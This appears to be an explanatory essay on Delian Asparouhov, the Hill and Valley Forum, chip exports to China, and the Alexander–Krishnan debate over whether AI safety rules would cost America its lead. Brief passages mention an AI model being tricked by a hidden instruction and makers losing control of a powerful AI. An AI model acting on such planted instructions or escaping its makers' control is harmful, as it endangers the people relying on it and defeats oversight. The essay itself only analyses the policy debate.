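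He admitted that some people find the analogy a stretch, and his version simplifies the history. Portugal's early voyages had royal backing, so they were not purely commercial, and much of the later income came from gold and enslaved people. China also kept its naval power, and Ming ships defeated a Portuguese fleet off southern China in 1521. The history better supports the narrower lesson that an expedition is easier to continue after a new ruler loses interest if it earns money.

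He applied the comparison to American companies too. Blue Origin had just flown the singer Katy Perry to the edge of space, which he thought was rather like bringing an elephant for the emperor. Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, was closer to a Portuguese trading post because it brought in billions of dollars. He thought that without such a business, China's moon program might fade within 30 years, however impressive its landings.

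But Asparouhov said he assumes the opposite by default, because "you should never underestimate" an enemy. Only a handful of lunar craters are clearly known to hold ice. China could reach them first, mine the ice and turn it into rocket propellant. Launching water from the moon takes far less energy than lifting it from Earth, so a project that began with state money could become profitable. He said China was also keeping to its schedule, and had built the space station it promised.

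The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries from claiming territory on the moon, but the first country to build at a crater could still keep others away, because a landing throws up dust that can damage nearby equipment.

By March 2026 he was more cheerful. Jared Isaacman, NASA's administrator, had announced a plan at that year's forum for monthly robotic moon landings starting in 2027. Asparouhov interviewed him on stage and then said on TBPN's *Hill & Valley Gigastream, Apple's Next CEO, OpenAI's Non-Profit* (2026) that he had been asking for more frequent landings. He thought a rover could be making hydrogen fuel from lunar ice as early as 2027. He also bet that Founders Fund would lead an investment of more than $10 million in a lunar ice mining company by March 2031.

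Asparouhov's company, Varda, would also benefit from being able to buy lunar ice. It flushes its bioreactors with water between runs and has to launch all of that water from Earth. His worry about Chinese control of the ice may be sincere, but he also has a commercial interest in it.

### How the forum grew

The Hill and Valley Forum grew out of a private dinner in Washington in March 2023, the same week that TikTok's chief executive testified before Congress. Its organizers called the 2025 gathering the fourth annual one, so they may count a meeting before that dinner. Asparouhov founded the forum with Jacob Helberg, then an adviser to the software company Palantir, and Christian Garrett, a partner at the investment firm 137 Ventures. Helberg campaigned for a law to make TikTok's Chinese owner sell the app or lose the American market, though co-founding the forum with him doesn't show that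 Asparouhov took part in the campaign. Congress passed such a law in April 2024.

Helberg told TBPN that the idea came from conversations with his two co-founders about the distrust between Silicon Valley and Congress. Lawmakers had come to think that the country's best engineers worked on advertising, and the founders wanted to show them companies working on harder problems.

The Hill & Valley Forum grew quickly. Its 2024 speakers included the investor Vinod Khosla and Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, according to the forum. In 2025 it filled a room in the Capitol, and an investor who attended guessed that the crowd was ten times larger than before. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, spoke, as did the House speaker and senators from both parties.

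The three founders spoke on different topics at the 2025 opening. Garrett talked about rebuilding ties between Silicon Valley and the government, Asparouhov about competition with China, and Helberg about what he called a reindustrialization revolution. Helberg had told reporters the day before that reindustrialization would replace globalization as the "organizing principle of the 2020s." Asparouhov's investments fit Helberg's forecast.

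On July 23, 2025, the forum and the All-In podcast co-hosted a summit in Washington where Trump launched his AI Action Plan and signed three executive orders. A week earlier, Asparouhov said on TBPN that the event would focus on data centers, energy and industrial robots, with an emphasis on American jobs. He named David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, and Michael Kratsios, the White House head of science policy, as the main architects of the policy. Asparouhov was therefore a host of the launch, but nothing he said suggests that he wrote the policy.

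### How close the race is

In late 2026 the race in AI models is fairly close. The strongest public models are American, and the best open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind. The machine learning researcher Sebastian Raschka reported in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, led the open-weight models on one independent index on December 3.

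So China is ahead in the one area where Asparouhov thought national AI programs had real influence. But that influence depends on Chinese companies continuing to give their models away. In November, Alibaba launched its flagship, Qwen4-Max, without releasing the weights.

China appears to be well behind the United States in computing capacity. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centers, had only about 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. The estimate compares only two sites, so it can't give the national ratio. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones use more energy for the same work.

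A country short of chips can still train a good model, but it has less capacity to run it for millions of users or test new ideas. Huawei is making some progress. DeepSeek said in December that Huawei's newest chips were already handling substantial live traffic for one of its models. The shortage supports Asparouhov's decision to focus on chipmaking tools, because a Chinese breakthrough in those tools would threaten the largest American advantage.

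In manufacturing, the United States is trying to catch up with China, so Asparouhov's description of China as close behind the United States doesn't fit. Helberg said that China and companies it controls had "the lion's share" of the world's production capacity. China's share of manufacturing output is closer to 30 percent, although it makes around 90 percent of the strongest rare earth magnets.

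He was dismissive of Chinese airliners, which he thought no American or European regulator would let local airlines buy.

### Investors and chip sales

Some American investors disagree that they should avoid China. In April 2025, Benchmark, a well-known venture firm, reportedly led a $75 million investment in the Chinese startup behind Manus, an AI agent. Asparouhov told reporters that this made Benchmark look more like the Chinese Communist Party. He said Bill Gurley, the firm's most famous partner, would be welcome at the forum if he chose to "focus on the West rather than our adversaries." Gurley did not respond to The Washington Times.

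When Asparouhov attacked Benchmark's investment in Manus, he did not address who would receive the money. Manus ran partly on Anthropic's Claude, so some of its spending went to an American model company. By Asparouhov's own account, AI application companies keep very little of the cash that passes through them. Benchmark was still helping Chinese founders build a valuable company, but China gained less than his comparison implied.

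Keith Rabois of Khosla Ventures, Asparouhov's former firm, sides with him. *Washington and Silicon Valley have found their common enemy* (Munis, 2026) reports that Rabois said at the 2026 forum that Khosla would not consider investing in China because the AI race was "existential." Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, called AI "an American birthright" and said China had it only because its labs trained their models on the outputs of American ones. His claim about China is too strong, since DeepSeek has published training methods of its own that other labs have copied. Sankar conceded that China was more practical about putting AI to use.

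The harder argument in 2026 was over Nvidia, which had recently won approval from both governments to sell advanced AI chips to China. House Speaker Mike Johnson asked companies "to keep American technology American" and to accept "some minor constraints." Senator Jim Banks was sponsoring the GAIN AI Act, which would require chipmakers to certify that American customers had a chance to buy advanced chips before any export, and to get a license to sell to countries of concern.

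Nvidia argues that its sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology and take business from Huawei. Its critics answer that China's greatest shortage is computing capacity, so each shipment narrows the American lead. The critics have the better case as long as Huawei can't make enough chips to meet demand, because each Nvidia chip then adds to China's total instead of just replacing a Huawei one.

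Smuggling complicates any rule on chip exports. The week before the forum, US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro with a scheme to smuggle $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China. In April 2025, Asparouhov had said that buyers in Singapore were reselling about $20 billion of Nvidia chips a year to China. He was quoting the figure from memory, and it appears to be Nvidia's total billing to customers in Singapore. Nvidia says that almost all of those products ship elsewhere, but that doesn't show that they went to China.

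He expected Nvidia to receive a mild punishment over Singapore. He was talking about chips reaching China in breach of the rules, so the remark does not show whether he would support the sales that both governments have since approved.

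## Whether leading China should outweigh caution about AI safety

Many people who want the United States to stay ahead of China in AI argue against safety rules because the rules would slow American companies down. No dated statement has turned up in which Asparouhov makes this argument, though he seems a natural person to make it and some people close to him do. No remarks of his have turned up about "doomers" (a dismissive name for people who fear an AI catastrophe), pausing AI development or a particular AI safety bill either. None of the 20 interviews in TBPN Digest's index has a title about AI risk, but titles don't show everything discussed in a long interview, and he may have addressed the subject on X.

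After Donald Trump appeared by video at the May 2024 Hill and Valley Forum, which focused on AI and national security, Asparouhov posted his best-known comment on the event: "In 2024, every major defense tech fund is sharing a stage with DJT." Newcomer and Renbarger (2024), in *Silicon Valley on the Hill*, took the post as a sign that the event was helping to normalize Trump. They also thought many speakers wanted to use fear of China to undo President Biden's executive order on AI and block further regulation. House Speaker Mike Johnson, for example, rejected government licensing of AI in his closing talk. These were the views of guests Asparouhov helped bring together, so they are only indirect evidence of his own.

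The closest evidence of his own views is from April 24, 2025. According to TBPN Digest's *Delian Asparouhov on Hill & Valley Forum* (2025), he complained that the Federal Trade Commission's antitrust case against Meta, which reopened acquisitions more than a decade old, distracted a major AI company from competing with China. He was also about to moderate a panel whose main request was faster environmental permits for data centers and power. He reasoned that if the United States built too little, people in poorer countries who couldn't afford ChatGPT would use Chinese models by default, and China would influence what those models would discuss.

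That July, Asparouhov returned from Europe with stories about regulation, which TBPN Digest summarizes. A founder in Eastern Europe showed him a building site and expected to move in within three and a half weeks. Asparouhov thought the building would take six to eight months to finish in the United States. In France, he met the founder of a profitable robotics business who needed to lay off 30 percent of the staff. The severance bill exceeded everything on the company's balance sheet, the government refused to allow a partial layoff, and the company closed.

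The forum has described its members as "technology accelerationists," and these stories fit that label. But a person can want faster construction and easier layoffs and still want AI models tested. Asparouhov also doesn't oppose every government limit on technology, since he regretted that Washington had so little leverage over the Dutch toolmaker ASML.

### Who makes the argument

Jacob Helberg, who founded the forum with Asparouhov, came close to arguing that leading China should outweigh caution about AI safety. A week before the 2024 gathering, he told The Washington Times (2024) that too much of Washington's debate was about containing the risks of AI. "We need to be moving as fast as we can," he said, but he was speaking about military AI and didn't mention any particular safety rule.

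The investor Marc Andreessen made a broader claim in an essay against AI safety regulation, calling Chinese dominance "the single greatest risk of AI." His firm, Andreessen Horowitz, then paid for a website opposing SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have made companies test powerful models before release, on the grounds that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI." David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, said Biden's order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same." Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* collects these examples and traces the tactic to 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting facial recognition would put American companies behind Chinese ones.

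Transformer has a side in this dispute, because its main funder, Coefficient Giving, also finances work on catastrophic risks from AI. A lobbyist with a selfish motive can still be right, so the argument needs an answer on its merits.

According to Renbarger's *In Washington, Silicon Valley's Iconoclasts Cheer an America-First Consensus* (2025), leaders from OpenAI and Anthropic supported much of the 2025 forum's America-first message and no longer paid "lip-service" to the safety concerns they had once stressed.

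### The four premises

The argument that leading China should outweigh safety caution needs four premises:

1. A lead over China in AI matters a great deal.
2. The lead is small enough to lose.
3. Safety measures would use up much of it.
4. Losing it would be worse than the added risk of moving fast.

If any of these is false, the argument fails. A lead that hardly matters isn't worth much risk, and a very large lead could survive a delay. If safety measures cause a delay of only a few days, the United States can adopt them and stay ahead. If hurrying makes a disaster much more likely, it could be a mistake even when every week counts. Speakers on China tend to focus on how valuable and fragile the lead is, and largely don't examine how much delay safety measures would cause or how risky haste would be.

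### What the lead is for

U.S. officials have wanted a lead for two reasons. Some officials under Biden thought artificial general intelligence (AGI) might arrive soon and suddenly, and that the first country to build it would gain a lasting advantage. On that view, a few weeks could decide the outcome. Trump's advisers have focused more on sales. Sacks defined winning as a world that "runs on the American technology stack," and a White House colleague called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction." If the aim is market share, a short delay to the most advanced model matters less than price and availability.

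Asparouhov's case for data centers is mostly about market share. He worries about people who will choose a Chinese model because it is free, and testing America's most advanced models would do little to change that. These people need a cheap or free American alternative. Kevin Weil of OpenAI told the 2025 forum, "I don't want the best open weights model to be a Chinese model." But American companies have kept their strongest models closed even though no safety law required them to.

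It is also unclear how hard China is racing toward AGI. China's main plan for spreading AI through its economy, the AI+ Initiative, doesn't mention AGI, according to Transformer, and the government has not pooled the country's computing power, which a state program to build AGI would require. The writer Scott Alexander argued in November 2025, in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, that Beijing is content to stay a year or two behind in models and hopes to win by putting AI into factories, robots and weapons sooner.

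The essayist Rohit Krishnan was less sure. In Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, he pointed out that the head of DeepSeek believes in superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and that the Chinese government can redirect money very quickly when it sees an opportunity. He is right that China's current plans offer little protection, because they could change. The best Chinese open-weight models are only some months behind, so the United States could lose its lead in models.

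### How much time safety rules would cost

Alexander looked at the main American safety proposals, such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. These proposals would require the largest AI companies to publish a safety policy, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models could help someone attack infrastructure or make biological weapons, and tell the government about dangerous results.

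He estimated the cost of testing from the budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that do similar work for about $5 million and $15 million a year. He allowed $25 million for a large company, about a thousandth of the $25 billion to $75 billion he guessed it would cost to train GPT-6. People at AI labs told him that complexity, staffing and delay would matter more than the cost of the tests, and suggested 1 percent instead. He added another 1 percent for likely future demands, such as outside audits and chips that report their location. With 2 percent taken out, if America could otherwise train a model 10 times the size of China's best, it could still train one about 9.8 times the size.

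The estimate depends heavily on how much a training run costs. If a company spends $2.5 billion on one, the same $25 million is 1 percent of that, before counting the cost of any delay. The rules would burden smaller developers more, though the proposals were written for the biggest companies.

Krishnan accepted 1 to 2 percent as a reasonable insider's estimate of the added cost, but he thought it measured the wrong thing. Facebook's legal department has around 2,000 of the company's 80,000 employees, or 2.5 percent, and he believes it slows the company by far more than that. (He later said the 2,000 was his own estimate and included people who aren't lawyers.) Alexander replied in the comments that he had already multiplied the direct cost by ten to cover such friction, so Krishnan was counting it twice. Krishnan answered that Alexander was thinking of it as a tax, while he saw it as "a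 structural limit on velocity."

The difference between a tax and a speed limit grows over time. Alexander treats a tenfold advantage in computing power as worth one to two years. By that measure, making training 2 percent more expensive puts a company about three to six days behind, and the delay stays about the same as long as the extra cost does. A company that works 2 percent more slowly falls about another week behind every year.

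| Effect of the rules | Delay after one year | Delay after five years |
|---|---:|---:|
| Training costs 2% more | 3–6 days | 3–6 days |
| Training costs 10% more | 15–30 days | 15–30 days |
| Work goes 2% slower | 1 week | 5 weeks |
| Work goes 10% slower | 5 weeks | 26 weeks |

Suppose the American lead is six months and China keeps its present pace. A 2 percent slowdown in American work would take about 25 years to erase that lead, and a 10 percent slowdown would take about five. Krishnan's objection could therefore matter only if the rules slow work by several times Alexander's percentage and stay in force for years. Krishnan gave no percentage of his own. The claim that safety would use up much of the lead remains unproven for the rules Alexander examined.

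Some of the rules may burden companies even less because companies already do much of what the rules require. One of Krishnan's readers made this point about the leading labs. For the same reason, these rules may not make anyone much safer, though they could still stop a company from dropping its tests when a rival catches up.

By contrast, if American companies paused for six months while Chinese ones carried on, they would lose the whole lead in this example. But Pause AI, one of the groups most in favor of stopping, mainly asks for a treaty that China would also sign. A lead also gives a country some time for caution. A country six months ahead could spend two months on tests and still be four months ahead.

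Selling chips to China could lose America far more time than testing models would. Alexander cites projections by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that large sales of advanced chips would cut America's advantage in computing power from at least tenfold to about twofold. He converts that drop to a loss of 8 to 17 months. He accuses Sacks of citing the race with China to oppose safety rules while working to loosen export controls. Krishnan agreed that some critics of safety rules argue in bad faith on this point.

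### Permits, antitrust and testing

Asparouhov's complaints about permits and antitrust do not commit him to a view on testing AI models, because these rules serve different purposes. Environmental permits are meant to protect air, water and neighbors, and they can delay a data center for months. Approving data centers faster would add computing power, but it would not show whether the models inside them are dangerous. Congress could speed up permits and require more model testing in the same law.

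The antitrust case has even less to do with AI safety. It concerned Meta's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp, and a federal judge ruled in the company's favor in November 2025. Asparouhov complained that the case took up Meta's attention, but Zuckerberg still reportedly offered individual AI researchers as much as $1 billion. Antitrust enforcement might even help the United States compete, if it keeps large companies from buying startups that would have challenged them. French severance law is a problem for employers with too many staff, which isn't the main difficulty for companies offering researchers that much money.

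Alexander draws a similar distinction among AI laws. He thinks Colorado's 2024 AI Act could do real damage because it requires schools, hospitals and businesses that use AI for decisions to assess it every year for discrimination. These duties fall on thousands of users, many of them small, and could slow AI adoption, the area in which he thinks China is most likely to win. Tests on a few very large models would not affect most of those users. Krishnan doubts that the two kinds of law can be kept so separate, because rules tend to expand after they pass.

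The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, whose launch Asparouhov co-hosted in July 2025, combines deregulation with some safety work. It opens by declaring that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. It calls for removing regulatory barriers, speeding up data center construction, discouraging state AI laws and buying more AI for the government, especially the military. It also proposes federal research into how AI models work internally, how to control them and how to make them withstand attack, and it asks a Commerce Department center to test advanced models for national security risks. The plan is evidently based on the view that the country can race and test at the same time, although a research program doesn't require any company to delay an unsafe release.

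Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's technology chief, sees American policy moving toward Europe's. She told Axios that the two sides often end up addressing the same safety concerns (*EU tech chief*, 2026). She has an interest in saying so, because she is responsible for the European rules, and in September 2026 the US administration was urging other governments at a G20 summit in North Carolina to avoid European-style regulation. Even so, the dispute had partly shifted from whether to have safeguards to which ones to have and how to impose them.

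Talk of a race can also discourage caution in China. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was in Shanghai when the plan came out. One Chinese participant at a meeting there said the plan's opening line made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. If American haste weakens their influence, both countries end up with riskier AI, and the United States gains less time than it expected.

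### The security case for testing

Helberg worries that caution will weaken American defense, but an unreliable model weakens it too. A model that misidentifies targets, or that an enemy can trick with a hidden instruction, may be worse than no model, because soldiers will rely on it. The military accepts that unreliable hardware poses the same risk, which is why it pays Varda for test flights.

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, applies the point to policy as a whole. He uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that removing oversight will bring security through dominance, and argues that the security problems AI creates call for stronger regulation. His argument is most convincing for rules that make a model more reliable or harder to steal, and less so for rules such as chatbot labeling, which may be worthwhile but have little to do with defense.

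Theft is the clearest case, because Chinese spies could erase a six-month American lead in models overnight by copying the trained parameters of America's best model. A security rule that delays American companies by one week would therefore make up for that delay if it lowered the chance of such a theft by about 4 percentage points, since 4 percent of 26 weeks is roughly a week. Alexander notes that SB 53 makes large developers disclose how they protect unreleased models. Krishnan answers that companies already guard property worth billions of dollars, and that theft doesn't seem to explain China's progress so far. Both points reduce the likely benefit of a new security rule, but a company may still spend too little on security, because it would not bear all the harm to the country if its model were stolen.

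### Weighing a lost lead against a disaster

Even a rule that does cost some of the lead can be worth having. The test is whether

fall in chance of disaster × harm of disaster > rise in chance of losing the lead × harm of losing it

Suppose a rule raises the chance of losing the lead by 1 percentage point. If a disaster would be ten times as bad as losing the lead, the rule is worthwhile when it lowers the chance of disaster by more than a tenth of a point. If the two would be equally bad, the rule has to lower the chance of disaster by more than a full point. Nobody has reliable figures for any of these, so people who agree on the test can still reach opposite conclusions about the rule.

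Alexander thinks regulation is probably neutral or slightly harmful in most futures, but that in a few it prevents human extinction or something comparably bad. He compares cutting safety rules for a 1 or 2 percent speedup to "picking up pennies in front of a steamroller." He also thinks a smaller incident, such as an AI-assisted biological attack that made a few people sick, would bring a political overreaction like the one in aviation after the September 11 attacks. He expects that overreaction to slow American companies far more than testing would.

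Krishnan asked Claude to simulate 1,024 possible futures by combining four settings for each of five uncertainties, including how hard AI is to control and how fast China catches up. He used the result to show how much the answer varied and didn't present it as accurate. Alexander objected that such a count could give equal weight to a future in which rules slow America by 2 percent and one in which a lack of rules kills everyone.

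Krishnan's stronger objection is that the proposed rules may not prevent the disasters Alexander fears. If a test can't detect a dangerous model, it takes time without improving safety.

The case for speed is strongest if AI becomes powerful enough to give one country a permanent advantage, and Krishnan agrees that in such a world "losing is forever." But an AI that powerful would also do the most damage if its American makers lost control of it. If AI turns out to be more ordinary, both an accident and coming second would do less harm. Krishnan compares coming second to becoming Europe, which he says is "not that bad."
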